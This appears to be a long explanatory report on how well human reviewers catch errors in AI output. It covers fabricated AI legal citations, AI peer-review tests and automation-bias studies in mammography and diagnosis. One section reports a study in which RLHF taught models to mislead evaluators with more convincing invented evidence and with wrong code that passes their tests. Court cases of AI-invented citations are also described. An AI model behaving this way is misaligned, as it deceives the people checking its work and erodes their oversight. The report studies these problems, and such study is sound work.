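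Justice Land (2026) wrote in *Payne v. State* that the state's highest court then sent Leslie a list of nine bad citations and asked her to explain them. She reported twelve more from her trial briefs that did not support her arguments. Even after the court's warning, she missed another, which the justices found. They also noted that one of her twelve appears not to exist.

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. It also threw out the trial judge's order and barred lawyers on either side from drafting the new one. Payne's lawyer said the delay could keep her in prison for months or years longer while she waits for a decision.

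The opinion does not explain how the trial judge reviewed the draft order. Comparing it with Leslie's briefs would not have exposed the false cases, because the briefs cited them too. A similar problem arose in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake AI citations famous. After the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had written those too.

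An experiment with AI reviewers suggests that a false source can be worse than no source. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether worked solutions to hard physics problems contained an error. When a solution ended in a wrong answer, giving the models the right answer raised their catch rate by about 30 percentage points. The researchers then gave seven of the models the solution's own wrong answer, labelled as correct. The models' catch rate fell to 39 points below its level with no answer.

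Even a correct answer key did not measurably help the models catch the 24 solutions, out of 237, in which faulty reasoning had led to the right answer. Similarly, a reviewer can use a medication chart to check that the letter has the dose the surgeon prescribed, but not whether that dose was suitable.

There are other cases like *Payne*, even in Georgia. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) dealt with a divorce case in which the trial court's order relied on cases that do not exist. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling about another such order, which the plaintiffs' attorney had drafted.

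### A law firm with a review process

Leslie did no checking, so her case is little evidence of what a proper check would have caught. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, had a review process, but on 18 April 2026 it apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with inaccurate AI-generated citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported.

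Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes the firm's apology at length. The firm requires AI training and tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. A separate review of legal citations then missed the AI's errors and others that people seem to have made.

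The firm made roughly 40 corrections across the motion and several related documents. Some only fixed formatting, while others replaced wrong page or volume numbers or removed quotations that were not in the cases. As in the maritime dispute, searching for the case name would not have exposed those quotations. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted some of the errors, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

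### What the case counts measure

Charlotin's database grew by about half in under five months, from 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 in October. Vaquill reports that 1,492 of the October cases were in the United States. Williams cites a figure of more than 2,293. Lee (2026), who compiles a separate British list, reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it reached 100 cases on 28 October, including suspected cases.

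With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many of those people are not lawyers, so the totals are an even poorer guide to how well lawyers check their work. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, found in October 2025 that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. The growth in cases could also reflect judges looking harder.

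Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two large computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Peer reviewers rarely look up every reference, so the invented ones probably got through more because nobody checked them than because checks failed.

### An experiment with deleted text

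Invented citations dominate the court records partly because they are easy to prove. Missing content leaves less evidence, so experiments are a better way to study it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had them reviewed by AI systems but no human reviewers.

Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the systems. To make the test hard enough, Litvak had to delete text as well as alter it. One deletion removed a statistical step that the paper's analysis needed, and another, in a different paper, removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

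On the final set, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. The systems missed different errors, so pooling all their comments brought the total to 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. For one of them, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

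Running the same general-purpose model three times revealed no further errors, which fits the earlier finding that repetition doesn't help with mistakes a model makes every time.

The experiment does not give a catch rate for missing content, because Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were deletions. An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. The top system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers and some must have been false alarms, but nobody counted them, which matters to anyone who plans to use an AI critic to help human reviewers.

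Litvak links the result to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models had to identify what had been removed from a document. The models did badly even when given both the original and the edited version. An ordinary file-comparison program would find the removals instantly, but a reviewer seldom has a complete version to compare against.

A list of what the output must contain can help a reviewer notice omissions. A reviewer who checks every paper for whether the researchers registered their plans will notice when that information is missing, just as an empty compulsory allergy box on a form shows that the allergy information is missing. The list helps only with omissions that its writer anticipated. It would not have helped a reviewer notice the omission of an unusual side effect that one patient mentioned to one nurse.

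### Checks that are hard to carry out

Checks differ in difficulty as well as in how long they take. Comparing forty dates with a record is slow but easy. Deciding whether a dose suits a patient with weak kidneys who takes five other drugs may be quicker, but the reviewer has to keep all of those facts in mind at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) use "verification complexity" to mean how demanding it is to check an automated system's output.

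The students in the flight simulator experiment were also working a joystick, so their automation bias may have come from doing several tasks at once. Researchers had generally held that this was the cause of automation bias, but Lyell and Coiera's systematic review also found it in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis, when the automated advice was complex to verify. A doctor reviewing a single AI-drafted letter in a quiet office can therefore still be prone to it. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on the person who decides.

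The studies in the review reported automation bias in very different ways, and few reported whether it differed significantly from a control condition. A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that people missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong. Contrary to expectations, harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either. A harder prescribing task does not necessarily involve a harder check, so this finding and the review's can both be right. Still, a hospital should not assume that its reviewers are safe from automation bias on simple cases.

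### When training removes the warning signs

An error that a reviewer can see today may not be visible in the next version of the model. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

Ratings can reflect only what the raters noticed. Suppose raters mark down answers that contradict themselves. Training can raise the score by making the answer correct, or by removing the contradiction and leaving the answer wrong. The second change is easier when the right answer is hard to reach. The model then makes about as many errors as before, but fewer of them contain the contradictions that people used to look for.

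Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run the code. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after RLHF.

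| Task | Before | After | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. If the error rate were constant, these figures would mean an escape rate about 60% higher on both tasks. Less effort by the evaluators does not explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

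Evaluators' comments show which signs of error disappeared after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

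The programming result partly reflects how the researchers set up the training. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. This reward tracked human judgments fairly well, but a wrong program could easily earn it. The models, built on Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, are also several generations old, and the evaluators were 35 online workers and ten students. The percentages therefore may not hold for current models or for professionals with more time.

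When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

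## Measuring how far a wrong output sways the reviewer

A pharmacist who reads a discharge letter with a wrong dose in it may miss an error they would have avoided if they had worked out the dose themselves. The dose in the letter can change where they look and how they interpret what they find. Researchers have measured this effect mainly in medicine, where they can compare a reviewer's judgment with a biopsy result or the judgment of an expert panel.

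### The same case with and without a suggestion

In the basic experiment, reviewers judge some cases with no suggestion, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one. The benefit of a correct suggestion is the rise in accuracy above the unaided level, and the harm of a wrong one is the fall below it.

Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time on their own, 90% with a correct suggestion and 60% with a wrong one. A correct suggestion then raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by 20. A study that didn't measure how radiologists do on their own would find only the 30-point gap between correct and wrong suggestions, which is larger than the 20-point drop that wrong suggestions cause.

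If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the overall effect on accuracy is

Change = (1 − e) × benefit − e × harm

With 5% of suggestions wrong, the radiologists in this example gain 8.5 points overall, and they still gain as long as fewer than a third are wrong. So their average can improve even while they miss errors they would have caught alone, as happened to the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

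Ideally, each case appears in all three conditions, with different reviewers seeing each version. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between cases can look like an effect of the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, and the made-up AI was wrong about three of them. Participants did worse on those three than on the other 18 even before they saw any advice, and the gap widened once they saw it. The wider gap doesn't by itself prove that the wrong advice did harm, because correct advice on the other 18 images would also widen it.

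Some studies find that wrong AI advice makes people perform worse than they would unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes one such study of 223 health professionals.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, though Sánchez notes that the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

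| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and the very experienced ones rated five or six correctly. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and Dratsch said it was surprising that the AI's judgments affected them too. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. This makes a finding look more dangerous than it is, so the likely result is an unnecessary scan or biopsy.

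Every reading in this experiment came with a suggestion, so the gaps in the table combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and perhaps some difference in difficulty. Harm is still the most likely explanation for most of the fall. If wrong suggestions did no harm, the 12 mammograms would have to be so difficult that inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate only a fifth of them correctly. A wrong rating does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same care.

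A smaller study used subtler errors. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a working AI system. The researchers secretly moved 30% of its recommendations by one category, a change that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes as plausible but not obviously wrong. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, they followed the altered one in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1%. That rate is not directly comparable with the percentages from Dratsch's experiment, which count correct ratings and so also reflect mistakes unrelated to the AI's suggestion.

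### Cancers that the AI did not mark

An AI system that marks nothing on a mammogram containing a cancer also gives the radiologist a wrong suggestion. If the radiologist misses the cancer because of it, the miss is an omission error.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied such cases with ten readers from England's NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 cases on their own and again at least six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. Lunit marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose many cases that Lunit had got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases, marked something harmless in another 14, and was right about the remaining 32.

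On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. That is a fall from 10 cancers to between five and six. Radiology news sites and Sánchez's review also report these percentages, which come from this study. Because the same people read the same cases both times, the study could measure how far they fell below their unaided performance, which Dratsch's design could not do.

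More surprisingly, among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% on their own and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

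The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general. With the AI, they recalled fewer women whose cancers it had missed and fewer healthy women it had wrongly marked, as would happen if they needed to see something more suspicious before recalling anyone. All the readers did the AI round second, so the order of the rounds could also have contributed.

The eye-tracking suggests that some of the failure arises during the search, before the reader has weighed any finding. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". On the cases that the AI falsely marked, pauses were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports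 this second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives it for the false marks.) Correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

These changes in gaze are small. Readers paused about 6% less often on images of the missed cancers, but their sensitivity on those cancers fell by about 45% in relative terms, so they may also have dismissed some tumours they looked at. The pause rate can't show whether they did, because it covers the whole image and could be the same for a reader who never looked at the tumour and one who looked at it and dismissed it.

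In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists became more accurate with AI support even though they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at the rest saves time when the AI has marked the right place, but it can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer somewhere else.

### Training and experience

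Many organisations hope that trained or senior reviewers will resist wrong output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues in Lahore report a trial with doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half the doctors received its recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then graded the answers.

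| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 |

About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so making the advice optional did not prevent the loss. The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss on those three was about twice the average, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

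As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody worked without AI advice, so these losses include both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Sánchez also points out that the trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice, but the training may still have helped.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) did measure unaided accuracy and found less harm. The study recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each examined three of 21 sets of arm or hand X-rays for signs of injury or disease. Participants answered on their own, then saw a heatmap of where the AI had focused, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 sets.

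| Group and AI diagnosis | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Working alone, both groups did better on the X-rays that the AI got wrong than on those it got right, the reverse of the ear study. Wrong advice lowered the radiographers' score by 4.3 points compared with working alone. This drop can't be seen from their final scores alone, which were nearly the same for both sets of X-rays (65.2% and 64.3%).

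The students' accuracy fell more than twice as much as the radiographers', and they reported changing their minds after the AI's diagnosis more often (32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3%). But the changes in accuracy were statistically clear only where the AI was right or the X-ray showed something abnormal, so these drops could be partly chance. Many participants also looked at the X-rays on their phones, which may explain why even the qualified radiographers did poorly on their own.

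Experience helped in Pesapane's study too. When radiologists saw the altered recommendations first, the least experienced followed them 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%, although each group had only two people. These studies give an organisation some reason to prefer senior reviewers, but not to assume that they will resist wrong outputs, since Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed cancers they had found on their own.

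### How reviewers come to agree with a wrong output

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have looked less carefully because the AI had already given an answer. They may also have seen the evidence against the output but discounted it, or started from the AI's answer and not moved far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Dratsch's experiment and the Lahore trial mainly recorded final answers, and a final answer alone can't show which of these happened.

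Taib's eye-tracking is the best evidence here that reviewers look less. But looking less cannot explain every case, because reviewers also abandon correct answers they have already reached. In another part of Pesapane's study, the radiologists read the mammogram first and saw the altered recommendation afterwards. In 61 of 180 such readings (33.9%), they changed a correct first reading to match the AI. They had already read the image correctly, so their mistake was to give their own judgment too little weight.

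*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar problem in radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. When residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. These cases would look like successes in a review log that recorded only the category. If reviewers both classify a case and decide what to do about it, an organisation needs to check both.

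Reviewers give different reasons for changing their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a category sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of a second reader, and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a reviewer who feels more certain after seeing the output has not necessarily checked anything more.

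Anchoring affects radiologists even without AI. In *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) studied how earlier diagnostic information can lead radiologists to overlook breast cancer. They define anchoring as forming an initial judgment from the available information and adjusting it until satisfied. Pesapane and colleagues use "anchoring" for the readings where the AI's recommendation came second, but Branch's definition better fits those where it came first. The 36.1% rate when the recommendation came first is consistent with anchoring, though radiologists who saw it first may also have looked less carefully.

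Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A second human reviewer may therefore add little if that person first sees what the AI or the first reviewer concluded.

The mechanisms need different remedies. A reviewer who looks less needs a reason to search the whole image or document, whereas one who discounts their own findings needs better evidence to settle a disagreement. Changing when the reviewer sees the output, or adding an explanation to it, can also alter these effects.

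### Following a system that is usually right

Some of this behaviour may be sensible. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while the reviewer alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 230, with the AI right in 190 and the reviewer in 40. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a disagreement should follow the AI, because it is right about 83% of the time.

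| What the reviewer does when they disagree | AI errors corrected | New errors introduced | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always overrules it | 40 | 190 | 200 |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 40 | 0 | 10 |

So following wrong advice doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. But a reviewer who always follows the AI catches none of its errors, however good their reasons, and the organisation is paying for a check that changes nothing. The reviewer is useful only if they can distinguish some of the 40 cases from the 190.

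Some clinicians can recognize when an AI's diagnosis is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed an image, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those. The AI was therefore wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements, and the doctors rejected its diagnosis in at least 33 of those, or about two-thirds.

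Overall, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, their first diagnosis already matched the AI's, so following the AI cannot explain the mistake. Wrong advice could therefore have led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis in at most 13 cases. With a good system and a task like this one, telling doctors to be more suspicious could easily do more harm than good. They were already wrong in 71 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's diagnosis.

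People can also get too little from an accurate system. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases, half of them with GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have ignored correct suggestions.

Reviewers have less reason to follow the AI when decisive evidence is easy to get. Skitka's students, for example, had little reason to follow a recommendation that their gauges contradicted. A lawyer who can look up a citation in a minute is in much the same position, and the AI's average accuracy doesn't justify skipping the lookup.

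It also depends on knowing how accurate the system is. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see one alert at a time and cannot easily work out such rates from experience, so they might trust a poor system for what seem to be good reasons.

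This defence partly applies to Taib's result. If an AI system detects most cancers, an unmarked mammogram is less likely to contain one, and it makes sense for a reader to be less suspicious of it. But the readers also searched less, so they had less evidence for disagreeing when the AI was wrong.

### How far artificial tests exaggerate the problem

Wrong suggestions were far more common in these experiments than they should be in clinical use. They made up 30% of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, 47% of the cases in Taib's and half the cases for the doctors who received altered advice in Lahore. The overall losses in such tests are therefore a poor guide to how many patients would suffer. AuntMinnieEurope notes that Pesapane's results show the direction of the effect, not how often it occurs in real screening.

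The harm from each wrong suggestion is a separate quantity, and a high error rate could raise or lower it. People who see many errors may grow suspicious. In Rainey's study, average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after three sets of X-rays. If trust also fell in other studies, the experiments could understate how readily people follow a system that rarely fails. On the other hand, no patient depended on the answers, and radiologists may take more care when one does.

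Invented errors could also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. This is a fair criticism of Dratsch's experiment and the Lahore trial, but it cannot explain Taib's result, because Taib's readers used a commercial product and faced cancers that it had actually missed. Taib's study has other limits, including its ten readers, its single product and the readers' limited experience of working with AI.

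As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. If Taib's median figures held for every reader, a radiologist would detect 71 of those 100 when working alone and 39 when using the AI. To make up for the difference, the radiologist would need to detect 32 more of the other 900 cancers with the AI's help, an improvement of about 3.6 percentage points. A screening programme might well achieve that, but the 32 women whose cancers the radiologist would have found without the AI would still be worse off.

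### Evidence from routine practice

Direct evidence from everyday work is scarce, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes for breast imaging. Hospitals usually record the final decision, but not what the doctor would have decided without the AI. In 102,059 virtual consultations described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list when they chose, so the figure could be high because the AI was right or because clinicians followed it.

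*Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which wrong computer output affected patients' treatment. The computer read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When it wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading about a quarter of the time. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Some of those clinicians might have misread the recording on their own, so the one-quarter figure measures how often errors went uncaught, not how far the computer swayed them.

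Radiologists in the German screening programme rejected more than half of the AI's alerts, so they did not follow the AI automatically. But the programme's figures do not show how many cancers a "normal" tag led them to miss.

The most reassuring evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. If the AI had also led them to miss many cancers, more women should have developed symptoms or received a diagnosis before their next screening. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with the AI and 1.76 without it. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they rule out a large overall increase. They don't rule out that radiologists did worse on the cancers the AI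 missed, because gains on other cancers could outweigh that harm.

Earlier software did less well. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recalls that US hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammography, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. Pesapane partly blames how radiologists read alongside the software. That is plausible, but weak software could have produced the same result.

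Using AI may also change how well people perform without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the endoscopists did lose skill, a later experiment would compare their AI-assisted work with a lower unaided score, so wrong suggestions would seem to do less harm even though the endoscopists were catching no more errors. An organisation can guard against this by measuring its reviewers' unaided accuracy before introducing AI and using that result in later comparisons.

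## Choosing when the reviewer sees the output and what comes with it

An organisation that sets up a review step has to decide when the reviewer sees the AI's output. The reviewer can judge the case first, see the case and the output together, or see only the cases the AI has selected. The organisation also decides what comes with the output, such as a highlighted region, a confidence score or a written message. These decisions can change how many errors the reviewer catches, even with the same model and reviewer.

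### Marks at the start or after a first search

Most experiments on timing use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible problems on an image. A mark that appears with the image immediately attracts the reviewer's attention. This helps if the mark is on the tumour, but if it is somewhere else, the reviewer may stop searching too early.

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) measured both effects by asking 163 people to look for a T among L shapes on a cloudy background that imitates breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, every image with a T also had a red circle, which surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. The table gives the share of Ts that people found.

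| Group | T circled | L circled instead | All images with a T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Circle right 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Circle right 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% |

People with the more reliable circles did best overall, but when the circle was wrong they did much worse than people with no circles. Unreliable circles did almost no harm, presumably because people learned to keep looking.

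The alternative is to hide the marks until the reviewer has recorded a first answer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that US regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they turn on CAD. The study compared the two orders. Twenty students, trained to recognise tumours, judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 100 of each 1,000 contained a cancer. The simulated software marked 60 of those cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and marked nothing on 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

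Students missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when they answered before seeing the marks, with no clear difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was right, students who had answered first missed more cancers (11%, compared with 6%). Kunar suggests that people who have committed to an answer may dismiss a mark that contradicts it. Having reviewers answer first could therefore do more harm than good if an organisation's software rarely marks the wrong place.

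When the software marked nothing, answering first made no clear difference. That is disappointing, because unmarked cancers are the ones Taib's experienced readers missed more often with AI. One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they know software will check the image afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on their first search if CAD was to follow. Kunar rejects this "safety net" objection because students missed fewer cancers overall when they answered first. But that result doesn't rule out the objection, because everyone in the experiment used CAD and answering first had no clear benefit for unmarked cancers.

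Some of the improvement may also come from how Kunar scored the answers. Students said only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. If the mark was on healthy tissue and the student mistook that tissue for a tumour, the answer still counted as correct if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. In a clinic, the woman would at least come back for more tests, but the doctor might examine the wrong spot.

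The students also worked quickly, taking about 1.3 seconds over the first answer and half a second over the second. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour spends over a minute on each. Half a second is too short for a new search, so the students were probably just deciding whether to accept the mark. A forced pause would help reviewers only if they used it to search again.

Letting the reviewer decide when to see the marks worked less well for finding cancers. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could ask for the marks after their first answer, and did so for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was lower (17% compared with 30%). They were not clearly more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer, so they seem to have had little sense of when they needed help.

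Earlier experiments by Drew and colleagues seemed to favor showing the software's marks only on request. People searched for a T and could click on an area to get the software's opinion, which seemed to limit the harm from wrong advice. But Kunar points out that Drew's team compared this only with having no marks at all, not with marks that appeared automatically. The team also awarded points for good searches, which may have encouraged people to use the software more.

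Whether or not it improves the catch rate, a recorded first answer shows what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. However, the reviewer must do the task from scratch. This is practical for reading an X-ray but not for writing a 40-page brief, because a lawyer who had already written the brief would not need the AI's draft. Before opening the draft, the lawyer could still list the precedents they expect it to cite, which would help them notice if one is missing.

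### Letting the AI decide how much review a case gets

If reviewers see only the cases that an AI system selects, they save a lot of work but cannot catch errors in the rest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI decided which ones needed two.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, one radiologist read examinations with AI risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without these marks. If the score was in the top 1%, radiologists were to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

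Results from the first 39,996 women screened this way show how strongly the score separated them. (The AI failed to score another 306 examinations, which are included in that total but not in the table.)

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

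A second reading of the 30,464 low-scoring examinations could have found few additional cancers unless the first radiologist was missing many. The trial therefore reserved second readings for the women most likely to benefit.

The figures for the whole trial come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

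| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
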